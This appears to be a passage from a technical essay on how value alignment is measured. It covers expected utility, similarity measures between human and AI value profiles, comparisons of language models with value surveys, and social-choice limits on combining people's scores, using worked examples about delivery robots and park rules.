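Scoring the final state also ignores everything that happens before it. Montes and Sierra mention that one could instead score every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. This would be better for a value such as safety, since people care about injuries during the ten steps even if everyone has recovered by the end.

When there are several values, it can matter whether the designer combines them before or after averaging over futures. The 2022 paper multiplies the equality and fairness scores in each final state, with an adjustment so that two negative scores don't give a positive product, and then averages the results. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and one scores 1 for equality and 0 for fairness while the other scores the reverse. The average of the products is 0, but the product of the averages is 0.25. The first figure is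 right if people want a society that is both equal and fair, and the second if they are content with a reasonable chance of each. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

### Why an expectation needs an interval scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when it makes sense to rank uncertain prospects by an average. They considered a person who compares lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a stated probability. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must be transitive. No outcome may be so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Finally, if she prefers one lottery to another, she must still prefer it after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportions, a condition called independence. If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that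 she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The theorem also gives a way to find the numbers. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery with a chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Carla was indifferent between 20-minute deliveries and a coin toss between 10 and 60 minutes, which is why 20 minutes lay halfway between the two on her scale.

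The numbers are unique up to the changes an interval scale allows. The expectation of au + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b, so when a is positive, these changes preserve the ranking of options by expectation. Other order-preserving changes can reverse which of two options has the higher expectation, just as recoding Carla's answers reversed a claim about averages.

An expectation also needs probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, these can be objective chances, a person's degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Giving all paths equal probability matches none of these unless there is some reason to think the paths are equally likely. The assumption is especially problematic for norms, because a sanction works by making violations less likely.

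The council in the litter example counted compliance and non-compliance equally, which gave Ana a score of 0.26 for the sweeping duty and 0.14 for the fine. Suppose instead that people have a 90% chance of complying under the fine and a 30% chance under the sweeping duty. Ana's score is then 0.36 for the fine and 0.17 for the sweeping duty. Her weights and satisfaction numbers haven't changed, but the council now has a good reason to choose the fine.

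### Strength of preference and willingness to gamble

Direct judgements of differences, like Carla's comparisons of gaps, can supply an interval scale without lotteries. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, credit Franz Alt and others with showing this in the 1930s. One such judgement is that the preference for $10 over $0 is stronger than the preference for $110 over $100. Most economists dismissed these judgements because they come from introspection instead of observed choices. The step numbers of Sierra and colleagues are judgements of this kind, since they record how strongly an agent prefers one state to another.

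If the judgements are consistent, they justify adding steps along one path, but they are not enough to justify averaging over different futures. Someone can judge that an improvement from filthy to passable streets is as large as one from passable to spotless, and still choose passable streets for certain over a coin toss between filthy and spotless ones. The average of her satisfaction numbers would be the same for both options.

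Economists eventually agreed that utility from lotteries is cardinal in the mathematical sense but need not measure how good an outcome is. *An Experimental Comparison of Utility Under Risk and Utility Over Time* (Abdellaoui et al., 2013) describes a broader consensus that cardinal utility has no meaning outside the domain to which it applies. Bouyssou and Vansnick's *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice* gives necessary and sufficient conditions for utility from lotteries and a measure of how good outcomes are to be the same function, up to a change of unit and zero. A key condition in *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* is that a person's judgement of the difference between two acts if one event occurs must not depend on results that both acts share if other events occur. A council member who regrets a failed rule more because it would have succeeded in a dry summer may well violate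 this condition.

The evidence on whether real people meet such conditions is mixed. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997) reports a study of 253 farmers that measured, in two consecutive years, how strongly they preferred one price to another and how willing they were to gamble on prices. The study clearly rejected a straight-line relationship between the two measures in favour of an exponential one. Most farmers were more willing to gamble than their strength of preference implied. There was no significant change between the years, but the correlation between a farmer's measurements in the two years was low, so they are not a reliable description of any one farmer.

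Abdellaoui and colleagues think that such differences can come from how people treat probabilities. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people act as if they had replaced each probability p by a weight w(p). A gamble between two gains x and y, with x the larger, is then worth

w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y).

The weight people give a probability is typically close to its true value at one third and furthest from it at two thirds. Suppose someone treats a two-thirds chance as if it were one half. She is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a certain outcome that is half as satisfying. A researcher who assumes expected utility would record the certain outcome's utility as 0.67, when it is 0.5. Questions that use a one-third chance would give nearly the right answer, so she would seem to have two utility functions.

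The researchers measured the utility of money in four ways. One used strength-of-preference judgements with no risk, and the others used choices between gambles or between a gamble and a certain amount. Under expected utility, the method based on two-thirds chances disagreed significantly with the other three. After the researchers corrected for probability weighting, all four agreed. This is encouraging for the use of direct judgements of satisfaction, but the experiment concerned only money, and the result may not carry over to fairness or privacy. The researchers cite a similar result for health, where people judged how bad it was to have migraines for different shares of the time.

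Even if the result carries over, a designer has to choose between the true probabilities and the weights people act on. An average that uses the true probabilities can give the highest score to a rule that residents would vote against, because they vote as if a two-thirds chance were only one half. That average still seems easier to defend, since few people would insist on the mistake once someone pointed it out. But its score measures expected satisfaction and does not predict what people would choose.

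### Sums of rewards

Current work on learning values sums over steps instead of averaging, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do with rewards. In their model, an agent follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward over a limited number of steps.

A sum and an average can disagree about which course of action is best. Suppose the reward is −1 per minute, and one route has two segments of 9 minutes while another has three segments of 7 minutes. The totals are −18 and −21, which favor the first route, but the averages per segment are −9 and −7, which favor the second, slower route. Sums also depend on where the zero of the reward is set when courses of action differ in length. Adding 5 to the reward for every segment changes the totals to −8 and −6, so the slower route now has the higher total. Rewards for single steps therefore need a ratio scale,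 such as minutes, rather than ratings from 1 to 5.

Maximising an expectation also uses more than a ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat a value system as only a ranking, so they count two functions as equivalent if they rank outcomes the same way. Suppose an agent can obey a norm or break it. If it breaks the norm, it is equally likely to get away with it, which is the best outcome, or to be caught, which is the worst. Obeying comes in between. Two functions can agree on this ranking but lead an agent that maximises an expectation to different choices, because they can differ on how close obeying is to the best outcome.

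| Score for getting away with it, obeying, being caught | Expected score of obeying | Expected score of breaking the norm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | Obey |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | Break the norm |

Both rows fit the same ranking. The problem arises with norms because detection and punishment depend on chance. A driver doesn't face it in a road network where each turn leads to a known segment, because they can directly choose the route with the highest total.

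If rewards add up, a ranking can reveal something about their relative sizes. For example, if an agent prefers three steps of one kind to two of another, the reward for the first kind must be more than two thirds of the reward for the second. With enough comparisons of long courses of action, the ranking could fix all the rewards up to a common unit. But these comparisons involve only outcomes that are certain, so they don't show whether the agent would gamble between courses of action in the way the totals imply. To test that, researchers would have to include gambles among the pairs they ask people to compare, such as obeying for certain against disobeying with an even chance of being caught.

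## Alignment as similarity between two value profiles

Researchers can measure alignment by comparing the values of a person or group with those of another agent or an AI system. They record how important each value is to each party, which gives each party a value profile, and compute how similar the two profiles are. A system's profile may come from its answers to a questionnaire, from ratings of the text it writes, or from utilities that researchers fit to its choices. Unlike scoring a norm or a course of action, this comparison does not require a satisfaction number for every outcome or some idea of which outcomes will happen.

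Comparing two value profiles doesn't involve outcomes, so a high similarity score doesn't show that the system will act well. The score also depends on which kind of similarity the researchers compute.

### Five measures

Write h₁, …, hₘ for a person's importance numbers and s₁, …, sₘ for the system's.

Kendall's rank correlation compares how two profiles order each pair of values. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs.

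Spearman's rank correlation replaces each number with its rank in its own profile. If there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of values and dᵢ is the difference between value i's two ranks.

The Pearson correlation subtracts each profile's own mean before comparing the numbers:

Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

Cosine similarity uses the same formula as Pearson correlation but without subtracting the means. If we draw the two profiles as arrows from the origin, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them.

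Euclidean distance is √Σ(hᵢ − sᵢ)², the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. Smaller distances mean greater similarity.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | Any order-preserving recoding of either profile | The size of every gap |
| Spearman | The same | The size of every gap, though it treats steps between ranks as equal |
| Pearson | Adding a constant to either profile, or multiplying it by a positive constant | The profile's overall level, and how strongly it separates the values |
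| Cosine | Multiplying either profile by a positive constant | The profile's overall size |
| Euclidean | Adding the same constant to both profiles | Nothing in the numbers, so both profiles must use one scale |

Rank correlations need only an ordinal scale for each profile, Pearson correlation needs an interval scale, and cosine similarity needs a ratio scale. Euclidean distance also needs the two profiles to share a unit and a zero.

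### The right order or the right weights

Suppose Carla's weights for safety, fairness and speed are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. She is choosing between two control systems for her robots. System A has weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, and system B has 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25.

| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 1 | 0.33 | How often do they agree on which of two values matters more? |
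| Spearman | 1 | 0.5 | How far do values move between the two rankings? |
| Pearson | 0.997 | 0.92 | Do the weights rise and fall around their average in the same pattern? |
| Cosine | 0.96 | 0.99 | How closely do the proportions among the weights match? |
| Euclidean distance | 0.18 | 0.09 | How far apart are the weights themselves? |

A ranks the values in exactly Carla's order but gives them nearly equal weights. B, unlike Carla, puts speed above fairness, but its weights are closer to hers. The Pearson correlation is higher for A because, after the mean is subtracted, A's weights follow a pattern similar to Carla's with much smaller differences, and the size of those differences doesn't affect the correlation.

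*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compares the values in a model's responses with a user's and, for this reason, reports two kinds of measure. Spearman's correlation shows whether a response keeps the user's order of values. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are, so it shows whether the response reflects how much the user cares about each value. For Carla, the divergence is 0.012 for A and 0.004 for B.

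If the systems use their weights in a weighted sum, the cosine between two sets of weights can indicate how often they lead to different choices. Suppose one option offers 0.4 more safety than another but 0.5 less fairness. Carla accepts it, since 0.50 × 0.4 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.05. B also accepts it, but A refuses because its total is −0.02. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that two sets of weights lead to different choices is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A would then choose differently from Carla 9.4% of the time, and B would do so 4.5% of the time, although B ranks the values in the wrong order.

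This result depends on the choices the robots face. Suppose the options are always equally safe and differ only in speed and fairness. Carla would give up 1.5 points of speed for a point of fairness, A would give up 1.06 and B 0.92, so A is now the better stand-in for her.

Rank correlation can mislead when the profiles consist of such weights, because the weights change with the units of satisfaction, as the driver's weight on fuel did. If a designer halves the satisfaction numbers for speed, the weight on speed doubles for Carla, A and B. Before rescaling to a total of one, the weights are then 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 for Carla, 0.36, 0.33 and 0.62 for A, and 0.52, 0.23 and 0.50 for B. B now has the same order as Carla and A reverses one pair, so their Kendall scores have swapped. Importance rankings don't have this problem, because people compare the values themselves.

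### Weights that add up to one

Like the ranks in Rokeach's survey, weights that add up to one cannot vary independently. Suppose Carla gives safety 5 points, fairness 3 and speed 2, then raises safety to 10 after an accident. Her weights change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, although she changed her mind only about safety. Someone who compared the two profiles value by value would wrongly conclude that she now cares less about fairness.

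The constraint also makes high scores easy to get on some similarity measures. With two values, the Pearson correlation between two profiles is always 1 or −1 (or undefined, if either profile weights both values equally), so weights of 0.51 and 0.49 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. With three values, a profile whose deviations from the mean point in a random direction would match or exceed B's correlation of 0.92 about one time in eight. Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high, because weights are never negative. A system that gave Carla's three values equal weight, and so had no priorities among them, would score 0.94.

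The statistician John Aitchison argued in the 1980s that researchers should compare shares of a whole through their ratios. One way is to take the logarithm of each weight, subtract the profile's mean logarithm, and compute the Euclidean distance between the profiles. This distance is 0.54 for A and 0.35 for B. It stays the same when the unit for speed changes, because the change adds the same amount to both logarithms and cancels out. But zero has no logarithm, so the distance is undefined for someone who gives a value no weight, like one of the simulated drivers in Shanghai.

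### Distances between moral cases

In 2023, Martin Peterson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed two quantitative measures of alignment that use distances in a space instead of differences between weights. Both rely on Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which represents a concept as a region in a space. Moullec and Douven explain in *Cheaper Spaces* that these spaces come with a metric, and the farther apart two items are, the less similar they are. In a space of colours, for example, navy lies closer to azure than to mahogany.

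Peterson had already applied the idea to ethics. He uses typical cases to represent five principles for judging technology: costs and benefits, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. A new case falls under the principle whose typical case is nearest. Researchers build a map of the cases by asking people how morally similar they are, then using multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places the cases so that the distances between them match the answers as closely as possible.

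What a measure requires of these distances depends on how it uses them. Suppose the typical precaution case lies at 0 on a line and the typical sustainability case at 10. People place a new case at 4, so it falls under precaution. System C places it at 5.5, only 1.5 from people's placement, but under sustainability. System D places it at 0, which is 4 away but still under precaution. D scores better if we measure whether people and the system apply the same principle, which requires knowing only which typical case is nearest. If we instead measure how far apart the placements are, C scores better, but we need distances on a ratio scale and a map that people and the system share.

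The raw judgements don't have to be that precise. Roger Shepard showed in 1962 that, given enough items, the order of the dissimilarities almost fixes the map, apart from its position, rotation and overall size. This works only if a map with few dimensions fits the judgements.

Similarity judgements may not behave like distances. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea.

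Another objection, from Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst, is that the moral similarity judgements behind Peterson's map are underspecified and subjective. Verheyen and Peterson replied in *Can we use conceptual spaces to model moral principles?* with new data in which moral principles did form regions. This is evidence that the map describes people's answers. But two people can call the same cases similar for different reasons, and a system could match their answers for yet another reason, then stop matching them when the cases change.

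### Conflict between goals

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, use a measure that does not require importance numbers. They divide life into problem areas, such as grocery shopping, and assume that each agent, human or artificial, has at most one goal in each. Misalignment in an area is the probability that two agents drawn at random have conflicting goals.

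Suppose six people want delivery robots to cut through the park and four want them kept out. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 24 disagree, so misalignment is 24/45, or 0.53. The calculation only requires knowing who shares a goal and which goals conflict. Stevens would call this a nominal scale, and recoding importance cannot reverse the result.

The paper gives (k − 1)/k as the upper bound when agents are spread evenly over k conflicting goals, but this is the limit for large populations, and smaller ones exceed it. Ten people split evenly between two goals score 0.56 instead of 0.5, and one person and one system with opposite goals score 1.

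The simple version treats a quarrel about groceries like a quarrel about road deaths. The full version therefore allows partial conflict, as a number from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the geometric mean of the two agents' importance weights. In one example, a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system have importance weights of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 for household shopping. The customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to move stock, and the recommender maximises the value of each purchase. Misalignment is

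(0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) + 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) + 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0)) / 3 = 0.42.

For food, where the goals hardly conflict, it is 0.09, and the average over both areas is 0.26.

These figures require much stronger assumptions than the simple version does. Importance must have a true zero, and a weight of 1 must mean the same for the customer as for the software. In Stuff (2025), one of the researchers acknowledges the assumption that what humans want and what AI wants can be compared. The researchers chose the example's conflict numbers themselves, but they define conflict as a probability, so one could estimate it by counting how often two goals clash.

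Kierans and colleagues let an agent's weights add up to more than one because, when they made the weights add up to one, the misalignment scores depended more on the number of problem areas than on the agents' priorities. Averaging over areas causes a similar problem. In their other example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian have weights for eight kinds of traffic event. If their goals conflicted completely in every area, the pair would score 0.70 on collisions with pedestrians but only 0.21 over all eight areas, because neither cares much about most of the others. Adding more minor traffic offences to the list would lower the score further, even though the street would be no safer.

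### Language models and human surveys

*The Culture Within* (2026) uses two similarity measures in succession to compare language models with human populations. It first computes the cosine distance between the answer profiles of every two countries in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. It then uses Spearman's correlation to check whether countries that are close together in the survey are also close together inside a language model. Over 903 pairs of countries, the reported correlations range from 0.28 to 0.54. Geographic distance alone correlates with the survey at 0.25, and whether two countries are in different world regions correlates with it at 0.28, so the weakest reported result is no better than this regional baseline. According to the paper, the reported layers understate the agreement for two models, so the models' order could depend on the choice of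 layer.

Other studies compare the answers to each question. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the population's. Suppose everyone in a country picks the first of five answers, one model always picks the second, and another always picks the fifth. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same for both models, because neither overlaps with the population. The earth mover's distance is smaller for the first model, but calculating it requires a distance between answers, and researchers usually assume that neighbouring answers are equally far apart.

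A model can match people's answers to each survey question and still miss how those answers are related. Suppose half the people in a survey agree with both of two statements and the other half reject both. A model that always agrees with just one statement, choosing each half the time, matches the survey on each statement, but its answers have a correlation of −1, while people's have a correlation of 1. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore scores models from four families with a measure of how answers are related, as well as two measures that compare answers question by question.

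*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also compares structure. It represents Schwartz's ten values as points, fits the model's map to the human map, and subtracts the remaining distance from 1. A measure based on how values vary together does not depend on how high each value ranks, so a group of simulated people who all put power first could still get a high score.

The choice of measure can move a model from the top of an alignment ranking to the bottom. In a paper in IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025), Lomfeld and Hromada had eight small language models rank twelve social values 1,000 times each, with 12 points for first place and 1 for last. They did not compare the results with a human survey, but suppose a country's profile matched that of one of the models, Teuken-7B. Of the other seven, IBM's Granite-3.1 would be the best aligned by Euclidean distance,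 at about 3,900 points against 4,400 to 6,200 for the rest, and the worst by Spearman's correlation, at 0.46 against 0.53 to 0.70. The distance is small because Granite and Teuken both spread their points fairly evenly, but they order the values differently, with security first for Teuken and tenth for Granite.

The points call for caution because ranking twelve values 1,000 times should produce 78,000 points per model, and every model's published total is higher. An even spread of points could come from a more neutral model, as Lomfeld and Hromada suggest, or equally from a model that changes its answers whenever the values are listed in a different order.

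Rank correlation also has problems when most scores are zero. *Whose Values?* (2025), which studies the values people express in social media posts, gives an example in which two profiles each score 1 on a single, different value and 0 on the other eighteen. Their Spearman correlation is about −0.05, although they agree on seventeen of the 19 values. If both profiles are all zeros, they agree perfectly but their correlation is undefined. The researchers still used Spearman's correlation because Schwartz's theory concerns relative priorities, and they report similar results with Pearson's.

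How researchers obtain a value profile may matter more than which measure they choose. *STONIC* (2026) scores language models on Schwartz's ten values through four different interfaces. Between two of these interfaces, universalism falls from second to ninth and conformity rises from ninth to third. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is only 0.15, though the samples differ in size. Human profiles can also depend on how they are obtained. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reduces the World Values Survey to Schwartz's ten values by having five language models decide which values each question measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. The researchers treat such unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but Schwartz's own survey places true friendship under benevolence.

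Problems with the surveys also affect comparisons between countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, cites Alemán and Woods (2016). They found that, outside advanced post-industrial democracies, the World Values Survey's value scales lack even the metric invariance that a shared unit requires. So a distance between a model and a country may partly reflect how people there use the questionnaire.

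A model's similarity to people is easier to interpret alongside people's similarity to one another. *EigenBench* (2025) makes this comparison for judgements of kindness. People and language models compared pairs of responses, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate how much each judge trusted each model, then measured the distances between judges. The average distance between a person and a model was about the same as between two people. Comparing these averages doesn't require knowing what one unit of distance means, because both use the same unit. But a model can have this average distance while being close to one group of people and far from another.

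## Adding alignment scores across people

Norms, like language models, can suit some people better than others. Giving a norm a single score for a whole town requires combining the residents' scores.

Sierra and colleagues suggest taking the unweighted average, across agents, of how strongly each agent prefers one state to another. Barez and Torr use the same formula in *Measuring Value Alignment*, where 1 means complete alignment and −1 complete misalignment. They warn that the choice between methods, such as utilitarian or egalitarian ones, can strongly affect the outcome, but they don't work out what each method requires of the scores.

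Suppose the council is considering two rules for the park. A lead rule would make owners keep their dogs on a lead, and a dusk rule would close the park at nightfall. Ana and Ben each score both rules between −1 and 1.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum if Ben's scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead rule | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dusk rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The lead rule wins by 0.5 to 0.4, and using means instead of sums doesn't change the order. If we double Ben's scores, the dusk rule wins by 0.6 to 0.4, though his scores are still well within the range from −1 to 1. Ben would make the same choices with either set of scores, even between gambles, so we can't tell from his choices which set is right. The shared range limits how large a score can be, but it doesn't fix how much a step of 0.1 is worth to each person.

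The result depends on one missing number. Write r for how many of Ana's points one of Ben's points is worth. Choosing the lead rule instead of the dusk rule gains Ana 0.4 points and costs Ben 0.3 of his, so the lead rule wins if r is below 4/3 and the dusk rule wins if r is above it. The plain mean assumes that r is 1. (It also rewards exaggeration. If Ben reports −1 and 1, the dusk rule wins by 1.2 to −0.4.)

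### What may be compared between people

Economists studied this problem long before anyone computed alignment scores. Amartya Sen set out a general framework in 1970, and Kevin Roberts and others worked out its consequences over the next decade. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reviews the results. It uses the term "individual evaluations" instead of "utilities" because the numbers can measure whatever an observer thinks matters about each person's situation, so the framework also covers alignment scores.

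A group rule takes everybody's numbers for all the options and returns one ranking of the options. The framework applies the recoding test to everybody's numbers at once. One lists the changes to the numbers that leave the information in them the same, and a rule is acceptable only if none of those changes alters its ranking. Which changes belong on the list depends on what may be compared between people:

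- Levels: Ben is better off under the dusk rule than Ana is under it.
- Units: Ana would gain more from a switch than Ben would lose.
- Zeros: the lead rule leaves Ben below zero and Ana above it.

In the table below, u is a person's score, a and b are the same for everyone, and aᵢ and bᵢ can differ from person to person. All multipliers are positive.

| What may be compared between people | Allowed changes to each person's scores | Group rules that survive |
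|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each person has a ranking | Any order-preserving recoding, different for each person | Following one person |
| Nothing; each person has an interval scale | aᵢu + bᵢ | Following one person |
| Levels | One order-preserving recoding, the same for everyone | Worst-off rule, median |
| Units | au + bᵢ | Sum, with or without weights for people |
| Levels and units | au + b | Sum, worst-off rule, sums weighted by position |
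| Zeros only | Any order-preserving recoding that keeps zero in place | Counting the people below zero |
| Zeros only; each person has a ratio scale | aᵢu | Product of everyone's gains |
| Levels, units and zeros | au | All of the above, and sums of square roots of positive scores |

### Why rankings lead to a dictator

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 explains the first row. He asked for a group rule that meets five conditions:

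1. It works for any rankings that people may have.
2. It returns a complete and transitive ranking.
3. It ranks one option above another if everybody does.
4. Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options.

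Suppose a group has two members, Ana and Ben. Ana prefers the lead rule to the dusk rule, Ben prefers the opposite, and the group sides with Ana. Now add an entry fee as a third option. Ana ranks the lead rule first, the dusk rule second and the fee last. Ben ranks the dusk rule first, the fee second and the lead rule last. The group still puts the lead rule above the dusk rule, because under independence the fee can't affect how those two are ranked. It puts the dusk rule above the fee, because both members do. By transitivity, it must then put the lead rule above the fee, although Ben disagrees. The group therefore follows Ana on a second pair of options, and similar steps show that it follows her on all the others.

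A tie doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the group treats the lead rule and the dusk rule as equal when Ana and Ben disagree about them. Ana ranks the lead rule first, the fee second and the dusk rule last, while Ben ranks the dusk rule first, the lead rule second and the fee last. Both prefer the lead rule to the fee, so the group does too. Since the dusk rule ties with the lead rule, the group must also prefer the dusk rule to the fee, siding with Ben against Ana. Similar steps show that the group must side with Ben on every pair, including the lead rule and the dusk rule, which contradicts the assumed tie.

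Sen showed that giving each person an interval scale doesn't help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Independence requires the group to compare two options using only people's scores for those two, and changing a scale's unit and zero can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. For example, multiplying Ana's scores by 0.025 and adding 0.195 turns 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.21 and 0.20. The group rule therefore can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, and has only rankings to use. Researchers who use lotteries or trade-off questions to measure each person's satisfaction carefully still can't get a group score unless something connects one person's scale to another's.

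*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) argues that comparing well-being across people is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result. The main alternative is to give up independence, as nearly all familiar voting methods do. The Borda count, for instance, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, so which of two options scores higher can depend on where people rank a third.

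That may be acceptable in an election, but d'Aspremont and Gevers show that it can work badly for judging whether an outcome is good. In their example, three selfish people divide a cake. In every division on offer, the first person gets less than a third and the other two split the rest equally. The Borda count and majority voting both rank a division higher the smaller the first person's slice is, because the other two people always prefer it.

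### Why the sum needs a common unit

Adding a different constant to each person's scores doesn't change which rule has the higher sum, because every rule's total changes by the same amount. Multiplying everybody's scores by the same positive number doesn't change it either. Multiplying only Ben's scores can change it, as the table of park rules shows. Comparing rules by their sums therefore requires comparable units across people, but not comparable levels.

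Conversely, if units are comparable across people but levels are not, the sum is the only rule that treats people alike and ranks an option higher when everyone prefers it. John Milnor found a short proof in 1954, which the park rules can illustrate.

Subtracting 0.05 from both of the lead rule's scores leaves 0.55 for Ana and −0.15 for Ben, which add up to 0.4, the same total as for the dusk rule. Since the group treats people alike, it doesn't matter who has which score, so we can list each rule's scores in increasing order, giving (−0.15, 0.55) for the reduced lead rule and (0.2, 0.2) for the dusk rule. Since levels aren't comparable, we can subtract any constant from the first position in both lists and another from the second. Subtracting −0.15 from the first and 0.2 from the second leaves (0, 0.35) and (0.35, 0). These lists are identical in increasing order, so the group is indifferent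 between the reduced lead rule and the dusk rule. The real lead rule is better than the reduced one for both residents, so it beats the dusk rule, as its higher sum implies.

This proof justifies the mean only for someone who already has a common unit. It doesn't supply one.

### Levels, zeros and products

The worst-off rule ranks options by their lowest score. The lowest score is −0.1 for the lead rule and 0.2 for the dusk rule, so the dusk rule wins. If we add 0.4 to both of Ben's scores, the lowest scores become 0.3 and 0.2, so the lead rule wins. The lead rule has the higher sum both before and after this change. Like the minimum across values, the worst-off rule requires comparable levels but ignores distances, so the dusk rule still wins if we replace everyone's original scores with their cube roots. The sums change from 0.5 for the lead rule and 0.4 for the dusk rule to 0.38 and 1.17,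 so the dusk rule then has the higher sum.

Comparable levels also permit the median, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed for elections in which voters grade the candidates. If five people grade a rule A, B, B, E and E, its median grade is B. A council could also take the median of labels such as "well aligned" and "poorly aligned", as long as the labels mean the same thing to everyone.

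The worst-off rule favors even the slightest gain for the person with the lowest score, however much everyone else loses. The sum gives no priority to the lowest score, so it treats scores of 0.9 and −0.7 as no worse than 0.1 and 0.1. When both levels and units are comparable, a designer can choose a rule between these two, such as one that gives a weight of 2/3 to the lower score and 1/3 to the higher. With these weights, the lead rule scores 0.13 and the dusk rule 0.2.

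Separability excludes this compromise, because it requires that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. When weights depend on position, an indifferent person's level can determine which weights the others get. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in the late 1970s that, for more than two people, only two kinds of rule satisfy separability and a few mild conditions. One is the sum, apart from how it breaks ties, and the other is the extended worst-off rule, which compares the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and so on. Roberts (2006) adds in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even with comparable levels and differences, the feasible rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

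If only the zeros are comparable across people, the council can count how many people each rule leaves below zero. The lead rule leaves one person below zero, and the dusk rule leaves none. This count fits the common reading of negative scores as misalignment, but it ignores how far below zero anyone is.

If each person's scores form a ratio scale, the council can multiply gains instead of adding them. John Nash proposed this in 1950 for bargaining, where zero is what people get if they don't agree. The product can't rank the lead rule as it stands, because Ben loses from it. Suppose the council improves the rule so that Ben scores it 0.1, and that he also scores the dusk rule higher, at 0.4.

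| Rule | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Sum if Ben's scores double | Product if Ben's scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved lead rule | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Dusk rule | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

Doubling Ben's scores reverses the ranking by sums but not the ranking by products. As with the weighted product of time and fuel, the ranking by products depends instead on where the zero is set. If Ben's starting point were 0.1 lower, his gains would be 0.2 and 0.5, the products would be 0.12 and 0.10, and the lead rule would win. The council would therefore have to agree on the starting point, such as the park as it is today or the park before an earlier rule that Ben disliked.

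### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

When people's scores aren't comparable, the usual remedy is to rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, as designers do with values, and then add them up. This removes each person's own unit and zero, so doubling Ben's scores has no effect. It also has some appeal as a fair method, because nobody can gain influence by using bigger numbers. With two options, it amounts to a vote, because each person's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so Ana's and Ben's choices tie.

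A third option can break the tie. In both cases below, Ana and Ben agree that the entry fee is the worst of the three.

| Scores for the entry fee | Lead rule, rescaled total | Dusk rule, rescaled total |
|---|---|---|
| No fee on the list | 1 | 1 |
| Ana −0.2, Ben −1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Ana −1, Ben −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

This is the same kind of rank reversal that the useless third route caused for the driver, and Arrow raised it as an objection to the method. Whoever draws up the list can influence the result. d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection seems to lose its force if the list always includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. That would fix the scale permanently, but someone would have to find out what those outcomes are.

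Daniel Hausman's objection is harder to answer because it would apply even with a perfect list. The method treats everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst option as equally bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, when both have what they want, someone content with cheap food counts as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar. In the park example, the method would give Ben's mild annoyance the same range as Ana's fear of being bitten.

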